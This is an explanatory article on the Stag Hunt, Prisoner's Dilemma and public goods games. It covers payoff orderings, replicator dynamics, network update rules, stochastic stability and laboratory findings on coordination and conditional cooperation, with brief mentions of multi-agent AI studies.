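# The Stag Hunt, Public Goods Games and the Prisoner's Dilemma on Networks: Coordination, Free-Riding and What They Imply for AI Agents

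## The three games and how populations play them

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the public goods game are models from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In each, a group could reach a good outcome by cooperating but may end up with one that is worse for everybody. Economists, biologists and philosophers have used the games for decades to study why cooperation breaks down, and researchers who build AI agents now use them too. The games differ in why a sensible person might refuse to cooperate, and that difference affects what happens when people play with only a few contacts instead of a whole population.

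### One case of each game

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on firearms charges. Each suspect is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess, and both do worse than if they had stayed silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain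 it to an audience of psychologists.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) assigns a value of 3 to a hare, which a hunter can catch alone, 4 to a share of a stag, which takes both hunters to catch, and 0 to trying for a stag alone. A hunter who is sure her partner will hunt stag should do the same, since her share is worth one point more than a hare. If she doubts him, the hare looks better, and he may doubt her only because she might doubt him.

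A public goods game has more than two players. Each of N people can put a stake into a common pot or keep it. The pot grows by a factor r and is then split equally among all N, including those who didn't contribute. With five players, a stake of 1 and r = 3, if everyone contributes, the pot grows from 5 to 15 and each player gets 3 back, for a net gain of 2. If one player keeps her stake, the other four produce a pot of 12 and everyone receives 2.4. The free-rider nets 2.4, while each contributor nets 1.4. In this linear version, every contribution adds the same amount, but some public goods are produced only if enough people contribute.

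The Stag Hunt has the longest history of the three games. Skyrms traces it to Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, where a man who ought to stay at his post in a deer hunt runs off after a passing hare "without scruple". Skyrms reads David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat as having the same structure, because one man's effort is wasted if the other stops. Hume also wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but he thought it close to impossible for a thousand people to reach such an agreement. In 2001, Skyrms complained that social philosophers had focused on the Prisoner's Dilemma when the Stag Hunt was the better model of a social contract.

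### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

The two-person games share one table, in which each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating means staying silent and defecting means confessing. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating means hunting stag and defecting means hunting hare. Each entry is the row player's payoff.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
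| **Cooperate** | R | S |
| **Defect** | T | P |

The letters come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. Researchers use the same letters for the other games, though the names don't always fit. When T is smaller than R, for example, there is little temptation to defect on a cooperator.

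The order of the four numbers decides which game it is:

- Prisoner's Dilemma: T > R > P > S
- Stag Hunt: R > T ≥ P > S
- Snowdrift, also known as Chicken: T > R > S > P

The snowdrift game is included for contrast. Two drivers find the road blocked by snow, and either can get out and shovel. Each would most like the other to do it, but if the other refuses, shoveling alone is better than staying stuck.

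Definitions of the Stag Hunt differ slightly in how they order T and P. Skyrms's numbers make them equal, because a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does. He also allows T to be slightly larger than P, because a hare hunter whose partner is hunting stag has no competition for the hares. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, require T to be strictly larger, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry leaves the order open. These differences don't change how the game works. Peña and colleagues also require 2R > T + S in all three games, so that two players can't earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

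One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Defection strictly dominates cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since T is greater than R against a cooperator and P is greater than S against a defector. Players can work this out from their own payoffs, without any view about the other player's character or intelligence.

When a player has no dominant strategy, her best choice depends on what the other player will do. The useful concept is then the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only her own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stag Hunt has two equilibria in which neither player randomises: both hunt stag or both hunt hare. In the corresponding equilibria of Snowdrift, one player shovels and the other does not.

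An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Szabó and Fáth point out in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that a central planner could easily improve on the equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but without one the players' own incentives would undo the improvement. Some critics of the Prisoner's Dilemma argue that if cooperation is not an equilibrium, getting rational players to cooperate is a problem with no solution, and that a game in which cooperation is difficult but possible would be a better model of social life. The Stag Hunt is such a game. Once players reach its good outcome, none of them gains by being the only one to change strategy. But with Skyrms's payoffs, a hunter who thinks her partner has a 50% chance of hunting stag should still hunt hare.

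### Greed and fear

A player can have two reasons to defect. She gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates if T > R, and she avoids a loss by defecting on a partner who defects if P > S. The literature calls the first reason greed and the second fear. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) uses these words only for the payoff differences T − R and P − S, and states that they don't refer to feelings. An AI agent or a company can therefore face greed and fear in this sense without feeling anything.

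The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear. The Stag Hunt has only fear, because a hunter with a reliable partner gains nothing by deserting him. Snowdrift has only greed, because a player gains by defecting against someone who shovels but not against another defector. A game with neither, called Harmony, poses no dilemma because cooperation is the dominant strategy.

Work on AI uses the same classification. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used it in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) to define social dilemmas for agents that learn by trial and error. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies it to learning agents whose rewards are unequal.

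The psychologist Anatol Rapoport's well-known index of cooperation, (R − P)/(T − S), roughly treats the severity of a dilemma as the sum of greed and fear, since it falls by the same amount whether an extra point goes to one or the other. Kitts and colleagues object that greed and fear have quite different effects once players interact through a network, even if each player responds equally to both. Whether people do respond equally is unclear. Several of the behavioural studies that Kitts and colleagues review found that people react more strongly to greed than to fear, and others found that either can undermine cooperation.

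### From two players to a population

Classical game theory is used to work out what a perfectly rational player would do. This settles the Prisoner's Dilemma but not the Stag Hunt, because both of the Stag Hunt's outcomes are consistent with rational play. It also does little to explain how a group of hare hunters might become stag hunters. Evolutionary game theory is used to study which strategies spread in a population whose members mostly stick to one strategy. A successful strategy can spread because players with higher payoffs have more offspring or because others copy them.

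The standard model is the replicator equation. Let x be the share of cooperators in a very large, well-mixed population, one where anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

where f_C is the average payoff of cooperators and f_D that of defectors. The left side is the speed at which the share of cooperators changes. It is positive when cooperators earn more and negative when they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone plays the same way, since a strategy that nobody uses has nobody to pass it on.

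The payoffs follow from the table. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, so f_C = xR + (1 − x)S. By the same reasoning f_D = xT + (1 − x)P. Subtracting one from the other gives

f_C − f_D = −x(T − R) − (1 − x)(P − S)

Here, greed is weighted by the share of cooperators, because only cooperators can be exploited, and fear is weighted by the share of defectors.

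To compare games it helps to fix R = 1 and P = 0, which Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, do throughout. Any of the games can be put on this scale by subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P. In the replicator equation this alters how fast things happen and nothing else. The difference in payoffs becomes S − x(S + T − 1), and it equals zero at

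x* = S/(S + T − 1)

At that share of cooperators, the two strategies earn the same. The outcome depends on whether x* falls between 0 and 1 and, if it does, on whether a population that drifts away from x* returns to it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors earn more than cooperators at every mixture of the two. S is below 0 and T is above 1, so greed and fear both lower cooperators' payoff relative to defectors'. Cooperators die out from any starting share below 100 per cent, and the sizes of greed and fear affect only how quickly this happens.

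The Stag Hunt and Snowdrift both have a point x* inside the range, and it is exactly one half in each with the payoffs in Leibo and colleagues' illustrations. In their Stag Hunt, where R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, this point is a tipping point. If 60 per cent of the population cooperates, cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 2.2, so cooperation grows and becomes more profitable still, until everyone hunts stag. If 40 per cent cooperates, the averages are 1.6 and 1.8, and stag hunting disappears.

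Their Snowdrift game has R = 3, T = 4, P = 0 and S = 1. When 60 per cent of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 2.2 and defectors earn 2.4, so the share of cooperators falls. At 40 per cent, cooperators earn 1.8 and defectors earn 1.6, so the share rises. From either side, the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors.

A game's name does not indicate where its x* lies. The table below gives x* for five sets of payoffs, including a Stag Hunt from *NetworkGames* (2025), a study of language-model agents.

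| Game and source | R, T, P, S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | x* | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Leibo and colleagues | 3, 4, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | none | cooperators die out |
| Stag Hunt, Skyrms | 4, 3, 3, 0 | −1 | 3 | 3/4 | all stag above x*, all hare below |
| Stag Hunt, Leibo and colleagues | 4, 3, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 1/2 | all stag above x*, all hare below |
| Stag Hunt, *NetworkGames* | 5, 3, 1, 0 | −2 | 1 | 1/3 | all stag above x*, all hare below |
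| Snowdrift, Leibo and colleagues | 3, 4, 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 | stable mixture at x* |

A population in which 40 per cent hunt stag would thus end up with everyone hunting stag under the payoffs in *NetworkGames*, but with everyone hunting hare under Skyrms's. Two Stag Hunt experiments can therefore differ greatly in difficulty because of their payoffs.

Even in a mild Stag Hunt, the equation never carries a population from universal hare hunting to universal stag hunting. When almost everyone hunts hare, a stag hunter almost always hunts alone and earns S, so stag hunters become rarer until everyone hunts hare again. Skyrms's answer to how a population can get from one state to the other is "you can't!" The difficulty in the Stag Hunt is reaching cooperation, which lasts very well once established, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma a single defector is enough to end cooperation even if everyone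 else starts out cooperating.

Finite populations behave much as the equation predicts. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, simulated 10,000 players who all interact with one another. Cooperators did very badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, coexisted with defectors in Snowdrift, and lost in Stag Hunts where fear was large. Roca and colleagues ran similar simulations from three starting shares of cooperators, and the starting share affected the outcome only in the Stag Hunt.

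### Contacts and update rules

People deal mostly with relatives, colleagues and neighbours, and companies with their suppliers, so real populations are rarely well mixed. Researchers represent such a population as a network, in which a link joins two players who play the game with each other. A player's degree is her number of contacts. Clustering is the chance that two of her contacts are also contacts of each other, which tends to be high in a village and much lower among the customers of an online shop.

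Many studies use a square grid. In the version that Kitts and colleagues describe, each player has eight contacts, the cells that touch her own at the sides and corners. The edges of the grid wrap round, so every player has the same number of contacts, or degree. Clustering is moderate because some of a player's neighbours are also neighbours of one another.

Real networks are rarely so even. In a heterogeneous network, degrees differ widely, and a player with many more contacts than most is called a hub. Scale-free networks are the extreme case. In the type that Santos and colleagues used, the share of players with at least k contacts is proportional to 1/k². For example, a quarter as many players have at least 20 contacts as have at least 10, and a few hubs are very large. Players in these models usually add up their payoffs over all their games, so a hub can earn more than its neighbours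 just by playing more games.

A network model also needs an update rule, which specifies how players change strategy. In one family of rules, players copy their contacts. Under the replicator rule, a player compares her payoff with that of one randomly chosen contact. If the contact earned more, she switches to the contact's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference; otherwise she keeps her own. When everyone is linked to everyone, this rule reproduces the results of the replicator equation. Under unconditional imitation, a player copies the strategy of her highest-earning contact, provided that contact earned more than she did.

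Other rules leave room for mistakes. The Moran rule has a player choose among her own strategy and those of her contacts with probabilities that rise with their payoffs, so she will now and then adopt a worse one. The Fermi rule, borrowed from physics, compares her payoff π_i with the payoff π_j of one randomly chosen contact and makes her copy the contact with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(π_j − π_i)))

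where β sets how closely she attends to the difference. At β = 0 she tosses a coin. With a very large β she almost always follows the better-paid of the two.

Under best reply, a player ignores others' payoffs and picks the strategy that would have given her the highest payoff against her contacts' last moves. Skyrms has his hunters revise their choices this way.

Copying and best reply can lead the same player to opposite choices. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table above and a defector with eight contacts, three of whom cooperate. She earns 3 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 17. One of her cooperating contacts, at the edge of a block of cooperators, has seven cooperating contacts and earns 7 × 3 = 21. Suppose none of the defector's other contacts earns more. She will then switch to cooperation if she copies her highest-earning contact, but keep defecting if she plays her best reply, because defection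 earns her more whatever her contacts do. On any network, then, players who give the best reply in the Prisoner's Dilemma will all be defecting once everyone has had a turn to revise. A network can help cooperation in that game only if players copy or otherwise depart from best reply. Kitts and colleagues acknowledge that it is disputed whether real people copy their successful neighbours, but they think the assumption is safer for companies, which routinely measure themselves against successful rivals.

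In the Stag Hunt, players who follow best reply can still cooperate, and the tipping point is the number of contacts who hunt stag. With Skyrms's payoffs, a player with eight contacts gets 8 × 3 = 24 from hunting hare. Hunting stag gives the player 4 for each contact who also hunts stag. The two choices are equal when six contacts hunt stag, and stag is better when at least seven do.

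## The Stag Hunt: why a better outcome can stay out of reach

With Skyrms's payoffs, a hunter whose only partner hunts stag with probability p gets an average of 4p from hunting stag, and 3 from hunting hare whatever he does. Stag is the better choice only if p is above 3/4. A hunter who is 70 per cent sure that her partner will hunt stag should therefore hunt hare, even though she knows that they would each do better if both hunted stag.

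### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the two considerations this hunter has to weigh. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for everyone than the alternatives. Here that is stag, which gives each player 4, compared with 3 for hare. In a symmetric two-person game like this one, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy has the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either strategy. Hare is risk-dominant because its expected payoff at even odds is 3, compared with 2 for stag. The losses from deviating alone give the same answer, since a player loses 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium.

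The value of the hare determines which equilibrium is risk-dominant. If a hare is worth h, the tipping point is h/4. When h = 1, a hunter needs only a 25 per cent chance that her partner will hunt stag, so stag is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. At h = 2 the two equilibria are equally risky, and at h = 3.8 she needs to be 95 per cent sure. Stag is payoff-dominant in all three cases. A more valuable hare can therefore leave hunters worse off. Two hunters who would have trusted each other to hunt stag and got 4 each when a hare was worth 1 may both hunt hare when it is worth 3, and get only 3 each.

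In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten argued that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because each can see that stag is best for both and that the other sees this too. But with Skyrms's payoffs, each hunter also has to be at least 75 per cent confident that the other will act on that argument. In 1995 Harsanyi changed his mind and adopted risk dominance as the standard instead.

### What rare mistakes do in the long run

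Under the replicator equation, a population of hare hunters never switches to stag, but the equation assumes that players never make mistakes. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) studied finite populations in which players occasionally make mistakes, and H. Peyton Young published a closely related analysis the same year. Rare mistakes heavily favour one equilibrium over the other.

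Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, explain the idea with a simple version of the model. Suppose 100 hunters each play against the 99 others in every round. Each hunter chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous round, except that with a small probability ε she does the opposite. With Skyrms's payoffs, she gets 99 × 3 = 297 per round if she hunts hare, and 4 for each other stag hunter if she hunts stag. Stag is therefore her best reply only if at least 75 of the others hunt stag.

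If everyone hunts hare, 76 hunters have to switch by mistake in the same round before stag hunting can take over. With 75, each of them would see only 74 others hunting stag and go back to hare. If everyone hunts stag, 25 mistakes are enough to end stag hunting, because each remaining stag hunter then sees only 74 others. With fewer mistakes, the group returns to what it was hunting before within a round or two.

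At an error rate of 10 per cent, 25 or more of the 100 hunters will err in the same round about once in 76,000 rounds. For 76 or more, the average wait is around 10⁵⁴ rounds. The population eventually leaves either state, but it leaves stag hunting so much sooner that it spends almost all its time hunting hare. As the error rate ε shrinks towards zero, the share of time spent hunting hare approaches 100 per cent. Game theorists call a state stochastically stable if its share of time does not vanish in this limit.

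In two-person Stag Hunts like this one, the stochastically stable state is the risk-dominant equilibrium. If a hare is worth only 1, the two counts swap. It then takes 25 mistakes to move the population out of hare hunting and 76 to move it out of stag hunting, so stag hunting prevails in the long run. Skyrms found the result for a hare worth 3 discouraging, because he wanted to know how a social contract could form, and chance variation seemed instead to explain how one might decay.

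The switch from stag to hare can take a very long time, though. If the error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the wait for 25 simultaneous mistakes grows to about 55 billion rounds, which is 150 million years for hunters who reconsider once a day. With a smaller error rate, the population spends more of the long run hunting hare but takes longer to switch, so a large population that starts out hunting stag may keep doing so for any period of practical interest. In a group of ten, three simultaneous mistakes are enough to end the stag hunt, and at a 5 per cent error rate that would happen about once in 87 rounds.

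Bergin and Lipman had a more basic objection to the standard model, which assumes that players make mistakes at the same rate in every state. That is hard to believe if a mistake represents an experiment. Stag hunters already earn the most the game offers and have little reason to try anything else, whereas hare hunters might experiment in the hope of something better.

In their example, hunting stag yields 8 with another stag hunter and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare yields 4 with a stag hunter and 6 with another hare hunter. Stag is therefore the better choice when more than 3/5 of the others hunt stag. (T is below P here, as in several of the experiments below, but the game still has both equilibria.) Hare hunters err at rate ε, and stag hunters at the smaller rate ε raised to a power a. In a large population, stag hunting prevails in the long run if a is above 3/2, because leaving stag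 takes only two thirds as many mistakes as leaving hare, and stag hunters' mistakes must be rare enough to compensate.

With Skyrms's payoffs and 100 hunters, the power has to be above 76/25, or about 3. If hare hunters err one time in ten, stag hunters would have to err less than about once in 1,300. This is demanding, and in the limit of very small error rates, it would not help if stag hunters made half as many mistakes as hare hunters. But Bergin and Lipman also proved more generally that, with suitable error rates, the model can come arbitrarily close to any long-run outcome that was possible without mistakes. The selection of hare therefore depends on an assumption about why people err, which the original models do not explain.

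Luck in who meets whom can also matter. In *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory*, Sánchez, Cuesta and Roca simulated a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 6 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting stag alone, 5 for hunting hare beside a stag hunter and 1 for hunting hare beside another hare hunter. The tipping point is where half the population hunts stag. After a set number of games, one player was chosen with probability proportional to recent earnings, and a copy of that player replaced another picked at random. With many games between replacements, the population went to stag whenever more than half of the players started as stag hunters.

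With only one game between replacements, hare took over a population of 1,000 from every starting share. Each replacement then copies one of the two players who have just met, whatever they earned, so the 6 that two stag hunters earn makes no difference. When a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the replacement always copies the hare hunter. A population that changes after only a few encounters can do worse than the replicator equation predicts, because the equation averages over many.

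### Hunts that need everyone

Hume doubted that a thousand neighbours could cooperate to drain a meadow, and Skyrms explains this by saying that the problem of trust multiplies when a hunt needs everyone. Suppose catching a stag requires all n hunters, a successful hunt is still worth 4 to each, and each of the other n − 1 independently hunts stag with probability p. All of the others hunt stag with probability pⁿ⁻¹, so stag is the better choice only if 4pⁿ⁻¹ is greater than the value of a hare.

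| Hunters needed | Required p, hare worth 3 | Required p, hare worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 86.6% | 50% |
| 8 | 96.0% | 82.0% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | 99.86% |

Lowering the value of a hare greatly reduces the trust a hunter needs in a hunt of two, but it hardly matters in a hunt of a thousand, where each hunter must still be almost certain of every other. This calculation assumes that hunters decide independently. If they tend to turn up or stay away together, perhaps because they have all seen the same successful hunt, each hunter needs less confidence in each of the others.

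### What people do in the laboratory

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment on large groups. The experiment used a minimum-effort game, a Stag Hunt with more than two levels of commitment. Each of 14 to 16 players chose an effort from 1 to 7, and a player's payoff rose with the lowest effort in the group and fell with the player's own effort. Any outcome in which all players choose the same effort is an equilibrium, and everyone earns the most when all choose 7. All seven groups nevertheless fell quickly to the lowest effort, while most pairs who played the game reached the highest.

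How confident each player must be in the others explains much of this. Suppose each player's payoff is twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own effort. Everyone earns 7 if all choose 7, and 1 if all choose 1, but someone who chooses 7 when anybody else chooses 1 earns −5. To choose 7 over 1, a player therefore needs at least an even chance that all the others will choose 7. In a pair, that means being 50 per cent sure of one person, but in a group of 16 it means being more than 95 per cent sure of each of the other fifteen.

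The cost of effort matters too, even in pairs. *An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas* (Iyer, Reyes and Killingback, 2014) describes an experiment in which two players chose efforts between 110 and 170. Each earned the lower of the two efforts minus a cost for every unit of her own. Most choices were close to 170 when the cost was low, and at or near the minimum when it was high. The equilibria were the same in both cases, so they could not have predicted the difference on their own. Extra effort always costs a player something but pays off only if her partner matches it, so she needs more confidence in her partner when the cost is higher.

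Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck tested in 2001 whether the tipping point is enough to predict how people play a Stag Hunt. They used three games whose tipping points were all 80 per cent. In all three, hunting stag paid 45 if both players did it and 0 if only one did, so only the payoffs for hare differed. Sixty-four people played each game for 75 rounds in groups of eight, with a random partner each round. The shares below come from a reanalysis in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020). The top row also includes people from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.

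| Hare's payoff beside a stag hunter / a hare hunter | Stag's advantage when a share x hunts stag | Hunting stag, round 1 | Hunting stag, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 / 12 | 15(x − 0.8) | 75% | 71% |
| 40 / 20 | 25(x − 0.8) | 70% | 55% |
| 35 / 40 | 50(x − 0.8) | 53% | 31% |

The average group began below the tipping point in all three games, so hare was usually the best reply. The games differed in how much a player lost by not choosing the best reply, and people moved to hare fastest in the game where that loss was largest.

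Another possible explanation is that hare is a much safer choice in the bottom row than in the top row, because its payoff there is almost the same whatever the partner does. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* describes an experiment that separated the incentive to give the best reply from the relative riskiness of the strategies. A larger incentive with the same riskiness did not change how often people hunted stag, though it made them respond more to the history of play. Changing the riskiness with the same incentive shifted behaviour sharply. Under either explanation, two games with identical tipping points can produce quite different behaviour.

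Dal Bó and colleagues also looked for a general pattern by pooling eight earlier Stag Hunt experiments with 970 participants. Hare was risk-dominant in 14 of the 18 versions, yet by the eighth round some groups playing these versions were all hunting stag while others were all hunting hare. The researchers then ran an experiment of their own, in which 70 students played sixteen Stag Hunts side by side for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Mutual stag hunting always paid 90 and mutual hare hunting 60. These are five of the sixteen games:

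| Hare beside a stag hunter (T) | Stag alone (S) | Tipping point (x*) | Hunting stag, round 1 | Hunting stag, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

People hunted stag more often when the tipping point was low, and experience strengthened the pattern. Whether stag was risk-dominant predicted their choices much less well. Stag is risk-dominant in the second game and not in the fourth, but more people hunted stag in the fourth, perhaps partly because a wrong choice there lowers the payoff only slightly. A dislike of gambling doesn't seem to explain why people avoid stag either. In other sessions the researchers paid participants in chances of winning a fixed prize, which removes the usual reason for a cautious person to prefer a steady payoff, and behaviour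 was much the same.

How often people hunted stag depended a good deal on the setting. When other participants played the third game by itself instead of alongside fifteen others, stag hunting rose with experience and reached a high level, even though hare was risk-dominant. Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether people struggled with a more complicated task by giving them one game with five actions instead of two. These players behaved like those who had played a single two-action game, so that kind of complexity did not explain the difference.

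None of these experiments directly tests stochastic stability, because no laboratory group plays for long enough. They ran for between 8 and 75 rounds, and in such a short time the outcome depends mostly on where a group starts and how its members respond to the first few rounds. The theory of rare mistakes explains little about either. In the experiment with sixteen games, 61 per cent of first choices were stag, a higher share than if players had thought their partners equally likely to choose stag or hare.

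People can also carry a rule from one game to the next. Frederick Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio reported in 2000 on groups of eight who played 75 similar Stag Hunts. The payoffs and the position of the stag option kept changing, so players couldn't rely on repeating the same move. Any convention that emerged in these groups was to hunt stag, whereas the received view at the time was that groups playing one fixed Stag Hunt repeatedly would settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), in *Coordination and Transfer*, repeated the experiment and got the same result.

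Their study began as a five-dollar bet. Van Huyck thought that people who had learned to hunt stag this way would also choose high effort in a minimum-effort game with eight players, and David Cooper thought they would not. They tested two groups of eight, and both learned to hunt stag but then quickly dropped to the lowest effort in the minimum-effort game. Cooper later pointed out that if each player follows the stag convention with probability 0.8, the chance that one partner will follow it is 80 per cent, but the chance that seven others all will is only 21 per cent.

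The two then designed a more forgiving test to follow the Stag Hunts. Eight players each picked a number from 1 to 7 and earned most by matching the number at a particular rank among the other seven choices, such as the lowest or the third lowest. The rank changed at random from game to game, so a single cautious player could not always lower everyone's earnings. People who had already played the Stag Hunts chose higher numbers than people who had not, and the highest choices came from groups that had settled on stag.

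Even in the harder minimum-effort game, groups that succeed under easier conditions can keep coordinating when conditions get harder. Jordi Brandts and Cooper found in 2006 that groups stuck at low effort did better when the rewards for coordinating went up, and some of the improvement lasted after the rewards went back down. In the same year, Roberto Weber started with small groups, where high effort is common, and added players later. The groups kept their effort high as they grew.

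## Free-riding in groups, and when a public good becomes a Stag Hunt

In a minimum-effort game, a player who is sure that everyone else will choose high effort should choose it too. In a linear public goods game, what she expects the others to do doesn't affect whether she should contribute. In the earlier example of five players with a stake of 1 and r = 3, a player who contributes adds 3 to the pot and gets a fifth of that back, or 0.6, so she loses 0.4 by contributing, however many of the others contribute.

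### The incentive in the linear game

If k of the others contribute, a player gets kr/N by keeping her stake and (k + 1)r/N − 1 by contributing. Contributing therefore changes her payoff by r/N − 1, whatever k is. When r < N, this change is negative, so free-riding strictly dominates. But if everyone contributes, each player nets r − 1, which is positive when r > 1. The game therefore has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma when 1 < r < N. When r > N, there is no dilemma, because a player's own contribution returns more to her than she put in.

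Economists call r/N the marginal per capita return. It shrinks as a group grows, unless r grows at least as fast. With r = 3, a contributor gets back 60 per cent of her contribution in a group of five but only 6 per cent in a group of fifty, although each unit she contributes creates a net gain of 2 units for either group.

The linear game is in fact a bundle of two-person Prisoner's Dilemmas. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, point out that one round in a group of N is equivalent to each member playing N − 1 separate games, one with each of the others. In the example, a contributor gives 0.6 to each of four people at a net cost of 0.4, or 0.1 per person. The payoffs in each pair are then:

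| | The other contributes | The other free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| **Free-ride** | 0.6 | 0 |

Adding up four such games gives the same payoffs as the group game. For example, a lone free-rider gets 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, and each contributor gets 3 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. Greed and fear are both 0.1 in every pair, and they are equal to each other for any other r and N. A well-mixed population therefore behaves in the linear game just as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and contributors die out.

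Playing in a group still differs from playing in pairs once players can react to each other. In four separate games, a player could defect on the one partner who free-rides and keep cooperating with the other three. In the group she makes only one decision. If she withholds her stake to retaliate against the free-rider, he loses 0.6, but so does each of the three contributors. They may then stop contributing too, especially if they see only the total and can't tell retaliation from free-riding. Punishment aimed at individuals avoids this problem, but the punisher gives up some of her own payoff.

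### How people play it

Many people do contribute, at least at first. To find out why, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would contribute depending on what others gave. The students played a single round in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so r was 1.6. The students first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would give if the other three gave 0 tokens on average, 1 token, and so on up to 20. A die later selected one member of each group whose table would count, while the ordinary contributions counted for the other three. This gave everyone a reason to take both tasks seriously. A player who cared only about money would have filled the table with zeros.

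Thirteen students, or about 30 per cent, did so. Half of the students gave more when the others gave more, which economists call conditional cooperation. Another six raised their contributions until the others were giving about 10 tokens and then lowered them. Only four of the 44 matched the others exactly. The conditional cooperators mostly gave a little less than the others, and only 12 per cent of the entries in their tables were higher than the average they were responding to.

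This small shortfall matters a great deal when people play repeatedly. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009), 140 students filled in the same table and also played ten rounds of the game, with new random groups each round. Before learning the result of a round, the students guessed what the others would give. Contributions began at 8 of the 20 tokens and fell in all six sessions, to about 2 tokens by the end.

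James Andreoni had found in 1988 that contributions recovered when he restarted the game, which is hard to explain if people had merely learned that free-riding pays. Fischbacher and Gächter looked for the cause of the decline by simulating the experiment with some parts changed. When the simulated players matched what they expected others to give, contributions stayed near 8, even though the players updated their expectations as the real students had. When the players instead followed the students' tables, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory.

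Contributions would have declined even without free-riders, because a group made up entirely of people who give slightly less than their neighbours also ends up giving very little. Fischbacher and Gächter showed this by replacing all the players with copies of one average player, who gives 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token she expects the others to give on average. If everyone expects 8, they each give 4.4. If they then expect 4.4, they give 2.8, and the round after that 2.1. Real contributions fell more slowly because people adjusted their expectations gradually and gave somewhat more than their tables implied. Free-riders speed up the decline and help to explain why it continues in the last few rounds.

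### Whether conditional cooperation creates a Stag Hunt

If everyone wanted to match the others' contributions exactly, a group in which all four members gave 20 would be stable, and so would a group in which all gave nothing. The game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma in money, but the players' preferences would make it a Stag Hunt with many levels of commitment, much like the minimum-effort game. The group's only problem would be to settle on a high level.

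Fischbacher and Gächter's average player does not face this kind of game. She gives the same amount as the others only when they give about 1.7 tokens. When they give more, she gives less than they do, so a group of such players has no second, high level of contribution at which it could stay.

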